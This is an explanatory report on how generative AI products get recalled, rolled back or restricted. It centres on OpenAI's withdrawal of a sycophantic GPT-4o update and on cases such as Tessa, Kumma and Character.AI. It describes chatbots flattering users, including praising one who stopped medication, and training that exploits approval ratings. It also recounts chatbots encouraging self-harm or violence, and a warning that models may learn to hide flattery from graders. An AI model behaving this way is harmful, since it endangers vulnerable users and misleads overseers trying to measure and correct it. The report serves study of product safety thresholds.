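# Recalls and Suspensions of Generative AI Products: What Triggers Them and How Thresholds Could Be Set

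## What it means to recall or suspend an AI product

Generative AI products are systems that produce text, images, sound or video in response to requests. The best known are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, but companion apps, search engines, coding tools and, lately, children's toys use the same technology. Companies sometimes pull these products after release because they turn out to be unsafe. The general term for this is withdrawal, whether it is temporary or permanent. Cars, medicines and cots have had recall procedures for decades, but the idea of a recall fits chatbots awkwardly because their users seldom have anything to send back.

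### From model to product

A chatbot has several layers, and a company can change most of them separately. The bottom layer is the model, a very large set of numbers (the weights) that training has adjusted until the model produces useful text. Pre-training takes weeks or months and exposes the model to enormous amounts of writing. Post-training then shapes its behaviour using example conversations and people's judgements of its answers.

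People outside the company normally use the model only as part of a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the science, gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Such a system also includes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places before every conversation. Filters, which are often smaller AI systems, block dangerous requests or answers. Users receive the result through an app or website. Other companies can connect their own products to the model through an API, which lets their software send requests and receive replies.

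A generative AI product usually runs on computers that the company controls, and the user's phone only displays the output. When the company swaps the model or rewrites the system prompt, everyone gets the change. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, all starting from a single default personality.

### Kinds of withdrawal

Five kinds of withdrawal recur, and they differ in how much they remove and for how long.

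- A *recall* takes out of use a product that people already have. For a hosted model, that means disabling or replacing it for its users: Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output.
- A *suspension* switches a product or feature off for a time and leaves its return open. The Singapore company FoloToy stopped selling its AI teddy bear, Kumma, in November 2025 while it ran a safety audit.
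- A *rollback* replaces a model version with an earlier one, as OpenAI did when an update to its GPT-4o model made ChatGPT flatter its users.
- A *retirement* ends access to a model permanently, as when a company closes an old version and deletes it.
- A *restriction* removes one feature, or shuts out one group of users, and leaves the rest running. OpenAI cut FoloToy off from its models while other customers kept their access.

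*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), the source of the Tay example, sets out a much finer scale of responses. A developer can block particular users, cap the number of requests per hour, filter outputs, forbid high-stakes uses or shut the model down, and can combine these measures. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, a company discovers that people are running its model as a swarm of autonomous agents for political sabotage. The company brings back an hourly cap on prompts for everybody except customers such as emergency services. Because the possible responses vary this much, a rule about recalls needs to specify both the level of harm that triggers action and the action to take.

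The Kumma teddy bear shows how these categories overlap in practice. Researchers at the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, found that Kumma would discuss sexual fetishes and explain how to light a match, and FoloToy's chief executive told CNN that the company had withdrawn the bear and its other AI toys (CP24, 2025). Stopping sales does not affect the bears already sold. Engadget's *Sales of a teddy bear were suspended* reports that OpenAI revoked FoloToy's access, which could affect those bears too, because Kumma used GPT-4o to generate its conversation. OpenAI's restriction on one customer may therefore have been closer to a recall than the withdrawal FoloToy announced.

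The EU AI Act distinguishes recall from withdrawal. *Article 3* defines a recall as a measure aimed at returning a system to its provider, or at "taking out of service or disabling the use of" it, once deployers (those who use a system in a professional capacity) have it. Withdrawal has a narrower meaning than in ordinary English and refers to a measure to keep a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market.

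### How this differs from recalling a physical product

To recall a faulty cot, the maker has to trace the buyers, contact them and persuade them to stop using it. Some will have moved house or given the cot away. Even removing a product from sale can fail. Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026), which summarises a Guardian story, describes a plush bunny with a link to ChatGPT that Amazon delisted after a campaign group's test. After 48 hours a different retailer was selling it on the site, and Amazon had to remove it again. The campaigners also wanted refunds for people who had already bought such toys, because delisting doesn't help them.

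A company can withdraw a hosted model within hours, without its users' addresses or cooperation. It can restore the model just as fast, whereas a scrapped car part can rarely be restored. Up to a point, this is a reason to withdraw AI products on weaker evidence than physical ones. But switching off a model becomes more disruptive the longer it has been in service. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few other products depended on Tay or on Meta's Galactica, which lasted three days. Shutting down a model that hospitals or energy companies have built into their work could break those applications and, in some industries, lead to deaths. It could also send customers to a less careful competitor. They propose arranging fallback systems beforehand so that an urgent shutdown does not cause another emergency.

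Developers cannot recall open-weight models this easily, because they publish the weights for anyone to download and cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that there is no way to carry out a "wholesale rollback" of the copies, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of open-weight AI, states that "once released, they cannot be recalled". Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take the files down, which deters casual misusers, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. Releasing a corrected version does not solve the problem either, since nobody has to install it. Downloaded weights are also harder to remove from use than a physical product such as a cot, because they do not wear out and anyone can copy them for free.

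A recall threshold is fully effective only if someone keeps control of access to the model, so nearly all the safety decisions for open-weight models have to come before release.

### Sycophancy, an awkward kind of defect

If a children's toy gives sexual advice, one transcript is enough to show that something is wrong. Sycophancy is harder to recognise. It is a model's tendency to seek the user's approval by flattering, agreeing or validating, even when this means saying something false or acting against the user's interests. A sycophantic model may abandon a correct answer when the user objects, praise a poor business plan, or assure someone with a delusion that she sees clearly. Sycophancy has become a recall issue in its own right. In December, the Iowa Attorney General (2025) and colleagues from other states asked thirteen AI companies to recall products whose dangerous sycophantic outputs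 they could not stem.

Training a chatbot on human approval, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), produces sycophancy if people tend to prefer answers that side with the user. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any answer, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that score well. When the choices favour agreement, the reward model scores it higher and the training amplifies it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the condition under which this happens. Let A equal 1 when an answer endorses a user's false belief and 0 when it corrects it, let r be the reward, and let β be the strength of the training pressure. For small β, the rate of endorsement changes by roughly β × Cov(A, r), with the covariance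 taken over the answers the model gave before this training. Endorsement therefore grows if endorsing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones.

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user pushes for a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Picking the top-scoring reply from increasingly large pools made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. Approval training therefore usually pushes towards the truth, but the exceptions are too common to ignore.

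Preference training is also only part of the cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured three open models after each stage of training on three sycophancy tests. Training on preferences raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the sycophancy came from pre-training and from the training on example conversations that follows it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) distinguished two kinds of sycophancy. Every model deferred to claims in the user's question straight after pre-training. Backing down in conversation when the user objects was largely absent at that point but present in every model after post-training. The models in both studies are small by current standards, so the proportions may not hold for a commercial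 chatbot. Still, the results suggest that a rollback may leave plenty of sycophancy in place, because it removes only what the latest update added.

Sycophancy is harder to treat as a defect than a false or forbidden output, partly because it builds up over a conversation. Each reply may be defensible, even kind, but forty in a row can lead to serious harm. Earlier experiments that Yao and colleagues review found that repeated pushback makes models abandon more correct answers than a single objection does. OpenAI conceded that, in the update it rolled back, it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. Tests made up of single questions are likely to miss this buildup.

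Users also tend to like sycophantic answers. In the two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than answers from a non-sycophantic model. Unlike the owner of a car with bad brakes, who wants them fixed, someone whose chatbot agrees with her about everything may give it five stars. Complaints and ratings, which ordinarily help reveal safety problems, can therefore miss sycophancy or even make the product look better because of it.

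The last difficulty is that sycophancy comes in degrees, and the degree depends on the test. SmolLM3, one of the models Yang and colleagues examined, scored 42.6% on a test of whether it abandons correct answers, 74.5% on a test of social flattery and 91.7% on a test of agreement with the user's opinions. Under a rule requiring a recall at 50%, the model would be recalled based on either of the last two tests but not the first. The right level isn't clearly zero either, since a person in mourning may need comfort more than correction. Shapira and colleagues add that even an automatic detector has trouble distinguishing neutrality from soft endorsement. A threshold for sycophancy therefore has to specify how much is too much, on which test and for which group of users.

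### Who can withdraw a product

The maker has the most direct control, but several others can act without its consent. The supplier of the underlying model can cut off the maker's access, as OpenAI did to FoloToy. Distributors can stop sales to new customers. Giella (2026) reports in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* that by early December 2026 Amazon had removed children's chatbot toys from at least eight brands but was still selling AI companions for adults. A day after that report, Verghese (2026) announced in *Breaking News*, for the campaign group Fairplay, that eBay was removing such toys too. An app store can likewise delist a chatbot app, but delisting does not by itself delete the app from phones.

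Governments can order a product off the market or forbid its sale. California has passed a four-year moratorium on certain companion chatbot toys for children under 16, and New York has passed a five-year one for children 12 and younger. Both take effect in early 2027. Orders can also apply to the models behind products. Anthropic suspended its top models in June 2026 after a US export-control order, according to a Nextgov report cited in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026). Courts can issue injunctions requiring a company to stop offering a product, at the request of a regulator or people who say it harmed them.

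Because so many parties can act, it is easy to confuse what caused a withdrawal with what the law required and what would have been a sensible reason for it. Amazon removed the toys after a letter from more than 150 organisations and experts and a critical PIRG report had put pressure on it. Whether any law required the removal is a separate question, and the two state moratoria were not yet in force. Neither the pressure nor the law settles whether a retailer ought to pull a talking toy after one alarming transcript, after ten, or at some rate per thousand conversations. Amazon told PIRG that brands must be pre-approved and meet additional safety and privacy requirements, but its statement gave no figure for when it would remove a toy. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues had urged AI developers to decide on their triggers before an incident happens, while admitting that work on where to set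 the threshold for a shutdown had barely begun.

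## OpenAI's rollback of the sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. This is the best-documented withdrawal for sycophancy. OpenAI published two explanations, and in the second it was unusually frank about how it trains and approves its models. Reporters later interviewed employees who had worked on the update. The record does not include any level of sycophancy at which OpenAI was required to act.

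### How training made the model flatter people

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, according to its post-mortem of the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). For each update, engineers test many small adjustments separately and then combine them in a new version. The reinforcement learning in post-training uses several reward signals at once: whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

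The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations). Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Changes that are harmless alone can be harmful together. Suppose an agreeing answer scores one point lower than a frank answer on the primary signal but two points higher on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If the ratings have a weight of w, the agreeing answer's overall advantage is 2w − 1. Raising w from 0 to 0.3 leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.4. A second increase of 0.3, also harmless alone, brings w to 0.6 and puts the agreeing answer ahead by 0.2, so training then rewards agreement. These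 numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its weights.

The role of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback in making GPT-4o sycophantic is less certain than most retellings suggest. OpenAI wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) are firmer in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that the teams that analyzed the update concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But OpenAI published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. It's also unclear how new the signal was, because OpenAI's first explanation described thumbs feedback as an ordinary part of its training.

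In the essay *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) inferred that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this model was too easy to exploit. People press thumbs-down when an answer frustrates them. Lambert had long wondered who regularly presses thumbs-up, and suspected that in aggregate those clicks reward answers designed to keep people engaged.

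### What the checks before launch measured

OpenAI put the update through four kinds of check, and three of them gave it no reason to stop.

The offline evaluations run a model on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI reported that the results "generally looked good", including those on behaviour. None of the launch evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their tests were not yet part of the launch process.

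OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a release, but they dealt mostly with malicious users trying to extract something harmful, along with high-stakes questions about subjects like suicide and health. A model can do well on most of these tests and still be dangerously agreeable, because a user seeking approval for a bad plan isn't attacking it. OpenAI also had evaluations for hallucination (made-up facts) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. It reserved red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, for frontier models and risky new kinds of product.

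In the small A/B tests, OpenAI gave some users the new version and compared their reactions with those of users on the old one. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of the winning candidate, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. This was weaker evidence than it seemed, because a model that has learned to please users will usually do well on a test of whether they are pleased. OpenAI had just trained the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which A/B tests also count, among other measures.

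Only the expert spot checks, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", picked up the problem. Experienced staff talk to each candidate at length and judge whether it behaves as the company intends. Some said this one felt "slightly off", but accounts differ on how plainly they named the fault. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language, and that three employees recalled a Slack channel the team had created to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI has not published the testers' notes, which could settle the matter.

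Managers then chose to trust good metrics over an uneasy feeling about the model. OpenAI said it launched the update because users who had tried it responded positively, and admitted that this was "the wrong call". Lambert finds the decision easy to understand. He estimates that a company in this position checks hundreds of signals before a release, and says that models often seem slightly odd in ways that are hard to pin down. Researchers also build their careers on trusting measurements over hunches.

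That defence would be more convincing if the fault had been unknown. But OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec that the model should not be sycophantic, and its rival Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI could have used such a test to get a score to weigh against the A/B results. Without one, the testers' objection was bound to look subjective.

### From release to rollback

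The update was live for only a few days, and OpenAI reversed it in two steps.

- On Thursday 24 April OpenAI began the rollout, and on Friday 25 April it completed it. Chief executive Sam Altman announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. By Saturday he had conceded that it "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).
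- On Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI decided that the model's behaviour fell short of its expectations. Late that night it changed the system prompt.
- On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version. This took about 24 hours, because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.
- On Tuesday 29 April Altman announced that free users had the old version back and that paying users would have it later that day.

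The system-prompt change was a stopgap. Willison (2025), a software developer, published a comparison of the old and new prompts after another user had extracted them from ChatGPT. The old prompt told the model to "try to match the user's vibe", while the new one told it to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The sycophantic tendency was in the model's weights, and OpenAI later confirmed that the old wording, which many people had blamed, had not caused it. A new prompt can go out within hours and dampen such a tendency, but OpenAI has since acknowledged that prompts affect a model's output less than post-training does. This is a good argument for making the quick, partial fix first and the slower, more thorough one afterward.

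Meanwhile, users were posting examples, two of which CNN (2025) reported. One user told ChatGPT they had stopped taking medication and gone on a spiritual journey, and it replied, "I am so proud of you. And — I honor your journey." Another claimed to have sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster, and ChatGPT told them they had "prioritized what mattered most to you in the moment". The second post was plainly a joke, but the first could have been either a joke or a medical emergency. Gerken noted in the BBC report *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* that OpenAI declined to comment on the first exchange.

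### What triggered the decision

OpenAI described its triggers only in general terms, as early usage and "internal signals, including user feedback". It published no count of complaints or harmful conversations, no rate per user or per message, and no severity rating, and it did not describe any level that those signals had crossed. The company made a judgement over a weekend, under heavy public criticism, and that judgement is the only basis the case provides for deriving a threshold.

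OpenAI may not have had a count of harms to publish. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. This is a serious gap for a product with 500 million weekly users. A failure that seriously harms one user in a million each week would harm 500 people a week, and perhaps only a handful would post a screenshot.

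The complaints came from people who disliked the flattery rather than people who believed it. A month earlier, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, but the emails did not lead to a withdrawal, whereas mockery of the April update led to one in about three days. Public irritation can therefore trigger a withdrawal quickly, but it is a poor measure of harm because it depends on how obvious the sycophancy is, and subtle sycophancy may do more damage.

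OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Altman had complained that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding by going back further. GG was less flattering than HH, the withdrawn update, and that seems to have been enough. A fixed limit on sycophancy would have required OpenAI to check whether GG met it too. Some users went on having long, damaging conversations with ChatGPT that spring and summer, after the rollback was supposed to have solved the problem.

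### How outsiders judged the explanations

In its first explanation, published as the rollback was ending, OpenAI said it had focused too much on "short-term feedback". It did not mention the expert testers, the A/B results or the missing sycophancy test. Willison (2025) had called this explanation "relatively thin", but he was delighted with the post-mortem that followed on 2 May, which he compared to the reports engineers write after a service outage. He thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. Lambert expected people to cite the post-mortem as one of the best accounts of how a leading laboratory decides to release a model. He also gave OpenAI credit for publishing the Model Spec, which says the model should not be sycophantic and so allowed everyone to see that this one had failed.

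OpenAI's fuller account did not satisfy everyone. Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, agreed that the company should have had tests for sycophancy but thought their absence was only part of the problem. He asked what such tests would have shown, and whether ChatGPT was really fixed. Readers can't answer either question from the post-mortem, because it contains no measurement of sycophancy before, during or after the update. Lambert argued that OpenAI had made its training more complicated faster than it had extended its evaluations. He also noted that the company tunes a single default model for hundreds of millions of people who want different things from it, a problem that better tests would not solve.

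Critics disagreed about motive. Lambert reported that a surprising number of respected people in the field thought OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and retreated only because of the reaction. He rejected this because the people who train model behaviour had told him that they weren't thinking about keeping users hooked at all. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later found that the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important metric for the product team by April 2025. Both accounts can be true, because the people who shape a model's personality may have no interest in engagement while those who choose between finished candidates look at engagement figures. They could then choose the more flattering one even though nobody had asked for flattery.

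Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* connects the episode to cuts in OpenAI's safety workforce during the previous year, including the May 2024 closure of its superalignment team. The timing fits, but the causal link is weak because staff noticed that something was wrong with HH before the launch. They lacked a test to back them up and the authority to stop the release.

### What OpenAI promised to change

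Most importantly, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as launch-blocking concerns, on a par with other safety risks. It also committed to block a launch because of proxy measurements or qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Under this rule, the testers' unease could have stopped the release of HH, but the rule would not have required OpenAI to stop it, because OpenAI did not specify how many testers must object, how strongly, or what evidence could overcome their objection.

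The company made several other commitments in the two posts:

- to add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, and to improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests generally;
- to give spot checks more weight in the final decision;
- to let volunteers try some updates in an "alpha" phase before release;
- to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations, which it had not done in April because it expected the change to be a minor one;
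- to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and to offer a choice of default personalities.

In the Fortune article *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) reported doubts about how far such measures could go. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford, told Goldman that fully addressing sycophancy would take substantial changes in how companies develop and train models. Adler warned that training a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious".

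### Whether OpenAI now tests for sycophancy

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, OpenAI published sycophancy scores for both in its safety report, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). (OpenAI removed GPT-4o, restored it after protests and later retired it.) OpenAI graded each model's answers for sycophancy on a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and might draw out a bad response. Lower scores are better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052, and the version that reasons at length before answering 0.040. In early A/B tests on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common with the standard GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

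OpenAI began measuring sycophancy before launch, and GPT-5 was a clear improvement, but the figures are of limited use for setting a threshold. OpenAI did not explain what a score of 0.145 means for users. It gave the live results only as relative falls, and a drop from 10% of responses to 3.1% is the same 69% as a drop from 1% to 0.31%. The comparison used the most recent version of GPT-4o, not the one withdrawn in April. OpenAI has not published a score for the withdrawn update, so nobody outside the company can work out how high a score was bad enough for a rollback.

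OpenAI also used its sycophancy score as a reward during GPT-5's training. This is a sensible way to reduce sycophancy, but it makes the offline result harder to interpret, for the same reason that thumbs-up data made HH's A/B tests misleading. Adler's warning also applies, because a model trained against a grader may learn to avoid only the flattery that the grader recognises. The measurements on live traffic are more reassuring because they were not limited to a fixed set of messages, but OpenAI did not explain how it graded them.

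OpenAI's later system cards put more emphasis on a related problem, users' emotional reliance on the model. In October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI added new evaluation sets, including one for emotional reliance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), published in March, introduced simulated conversations in which an artificial user, designed to be difficult, talks with the model at length about mental health, self-harm or emotional attachment. Graders check each of the model's replies, and the score is the share that comply with OpenAI's policies. This kind of test can catch problems that build up gradually over a conversation, which tests using single questions miss.

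But a model can discourage emotional dependence and still tell someone that a hopeless business plan is brilliant. The GPT-5.3 Instant card contains no sycophancy score. There is also none in the safety, health and hallucination sections of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026), or in those sections and the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). OpenAI may still run the test privately. In the Astra card, it did report better results than for the previous model on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and fewer cases of the model misrepresenting its work.

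The cards also indicate that a worse score is not "launch-blocking" by itself. GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than its predecessor on self-harm and on disallowed sexual content, and OpenAI released it anyway. The company reported that it had seen no increase in undesirable self-harm responses during online experiments, and that ChatGPT had separate safeguards against the sexual content. OpenAI had also relied on online results in its decision about HH, but this time it measured unsafe answers instead of user satisfaction, which is considerably better evidence. OpenAI also released GPT-5.5 Instant, although its share of acceptable answers fell from 0.867 to 0.703 on gore and from 0.857 to 0.806 on sexual content, both statistically significant drops.

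OpenAI publishes sycophancy results without giving a score at which it would refuse to launch a model or withdraw one already in use. It does publish reference levels for other dangers. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, it gives 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, as an indicative threshold on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work, and it applies extra safeguards to models it treats as highly capable in biology.

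## Products their makers withdrew after outside complaints

OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o resembles several other withdrawals in which outsiders noticed a problem and the maker acted without an order from a court or regulator. The five cases below span almost ten years. No account of any of them mentions a threshold of harm that the maker had set in advance, so the order of events is the best clue to why each company acted.

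| Product | What it did | Who complained, and how many cases were public | When the maker acted | What the maker withdrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay (Microsoft) | Posted offensive tweets | Twitter users; no total | March 2016, within a day of launch | The whole chatbot |
| Galactica (Meta) | Wrote plausible but false science | Members of the public; no total | November 2022, three days after launch | The public demo, but not the model behind it |
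| Tessa (National Eating Disorders Association) | Gave weight-loss advice to a person with a history of eating disorders | One user with screenshots, in the best-documented complaint | May 2023, within hours of the screenshots | The whole chatbot, "until further notice" |
| Kumma (FoloToy) | Discussed sexual fetishes and how to light a match | Testers at a consumer group; no total | November 2025, after the tests | Sales of its AI toys, pending a safety audit |
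| Character.AI | Allegedly encouraged self-harm and engaged minors in sexual conversations | Families, journalists and regulators; several lawsuits | October 2025, a year after the first lawsuit over a death | Open-ended chat, for under-18s only |

### Withdrawals within days

Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on a Wednesday as an experiment in learning from conversation. Tay could collect and imitate more language as more people talked to it. Fortune (2016) reported that pranksters, many of them from the message boards 4chan and 8chan, started offensive conversations with it within 24 hours. By Friday, Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, had said he was "deeply sorry" for the resulting tweets. Because the tweets were public, nobody had to persuade Microsoft that the fault existed.

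Meta trained Galactica, a language model, on data that included 48 million scientific papers, and promoted it as able to summarise research, solve mathematical problems and write scientific code. According to VentureBeat (2023), many people were appalled by output that sounded right but was factually wrong. Meta took the demo down on 17 November 2022. In a tweet quoted in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022), the team thanked people for their feedback and said it had "paused the demo for now", without giving a reason. The demo had been the easiest way to use Galactica, but researchers could still get the models, and The Conversation noted that the code remained available for anyone to use.

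Tessa is a more informative case because one person's evidence seems to have been enough to get it withdrawn. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, was closing its long-running helpline and promoting Tessa as a resource for people with eating disorders. Researchers had designed the chatbot to help prevent such disorders, but WYSU (2023), a public radio station, reported that AI features added later caused it to give weight-loss advice. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried it and read in its replies that she could lose one to two pounds a week by restricting her calories. She posted about the conversation on Instagram and sent NEDA screenshots. In an interview broadcast by UALR Public Radio (2023), she said the chatbot was offline within hours.

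NEDA at first denied the problem. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns to get harmful algorithms withdrawn, including the one against Tessa. It reports that when an Instagram user shared a harmful exchange, NEDA's vice president of communications accused the user of lying, then deleted the comment and retracted it after other users objected. NEDA later said that Tessa "may have given information that was harmful". The chatbot had been due to replace the helpline's staff on 1 June, and Fortune (2023) could not establish how the charity would run the helpline without it.

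The advice was dangerous because of who was likely to read it. Maxwell pointed out that it might sound benign to most people. Plenty of diet books contain the same advice, so a reviewer who didn't know the audience could have passed all of Tessa's answers. A severity threshold for a product like this has to take account of its intended users.

Kumma's maker stopped selling it because of what it said to testers, before anyone had publicly linked it to an injured child. In another case that Johnson and colleagues examined, the Korean start-up ScatterLab disabled its chatbot Lee-Luda after users' conversations with it spread online. In all of these cases, the complaint consisted of text that the maker could read, so the maker did not have to answer the much harder question of whether the product had caused a particular injury.

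### Character.AI's slower retreat

Character.AI, by contrast, faced allegations that its product had contributed to deaths, and took a year to withdraw the feature at issue. On its platform, people talk with AI personas, many of them created by other users. Dupré (2026) recalls in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that the company used to describe the platform as safe for children 13 and over. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, earlier that year. She alleged that its chatbots had groomed and sexually abused him and that the platform had caused his death.

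The company did respond at once, though not with a withdrawal. On the day of the lawsuit it introduced safety changes, among them measures to stop minors having sexual conversations with its chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Evidence of other problems then accumulated for a year:

- Soon after the lawsuit, Dupré's publication, Futurism, found a large number of chatbots on the platform devoted to suicide. One of them discouraged a reporter from calling a crisis line.
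- Two families in Texas sued over the treatment of children aged 11 and 17. They alleged that a chatbot had told one child to harm himself and had suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time.
- In March 2025 a user emailed the company's help centre to report hostile replies, including one that urged suicide. This email became public only in October 2026, when Kentucky's attorney general released previously redacted parts of a lawsuit against the company. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, describes it alongside other exchanges from 2025 in which chatbots allegedly encouraged starvation and self-injury.
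- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, began questioning seven companies about their chatbots' effects on children. Character.AI was one of them.
- In October 2025 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. It had logged more than 3,000 conversations, and it went on flirting with a reporter who said she was a child.

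On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company first capped their chats at two hours a day and planned to lower the cap until the cut-off. The company also introduced a system for estimating users' ages. Teenagers could still use the characters to make videos and stories. The change affected about 10% of the platform's 20 million users (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The ban took effect thirteen months after Garcia's lawsuit and eight months after the email to the help centre.

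The company explained the decision by citing news reports and questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". In doing so, it conceded that filtering out bad replies might not be enough. If the risk comes from a teenager's long attachment to an artificial companion, the product can be harmful even when no single reply breaks a rule, as with sycophancy.

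Futurism noted that the announcement mentioned neither the lawsuits nor any internal safety research. Leaving out the lawsuits is weak evidence about motive, since a company being sued has good reason not to link a product change to the claims against it. Leaving out the research matters more to anyone trying to derive a threshold. Character.AI published no rate of harmful conversations among teenagers and no comparison with adults, so outsiders cannot tell what, if anything, it had measured when it judged the risk too high.

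Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the restriction a "good first step" in a statement that Nolan quotes. But she objected that the company had not explained how it would verify ages, or addressed the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had become dependent on the chatbots. More basically, she objected that the design features that foster dependence remained for adults. Character.AI had withdrawn the feature only from the users about whom it was under most pressure, who made up about 10% of the total.

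Oberoi tried in October 2026 to reproduce the behaviour described in the Kentucky lawsuit and could not. This is mildly encouraging, but one person's test is weak evidence about a failure that may occur once in many thousands of conversations. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warns in *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), its case for a legal duty of care, that teenagers facing such restrictions may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, often without their parents' knowledge. It is therefore unclear whether the restriction reduced harm overall.

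### Character.AI's bankruptcy and sale

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing business problems as well as legal ones. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quotes its chief executive on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company blamed high development costs and had more than $50 million in debt. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that the company had agreed earlier in the year to settle five of the families' cases, including Garcia's. Lawsuits probably contributed to the bankruptcy, but nobody has published figures that separate their cost from the cost of running the models.

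Character.ai kept its platform running during its bankruptcy and said it would wind it down only if it found no buyer. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, names the winning bidder as Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company set up in November, which bid more than $32 million and intends to continue the service. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain other assets. Both deals need court approval, and the court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

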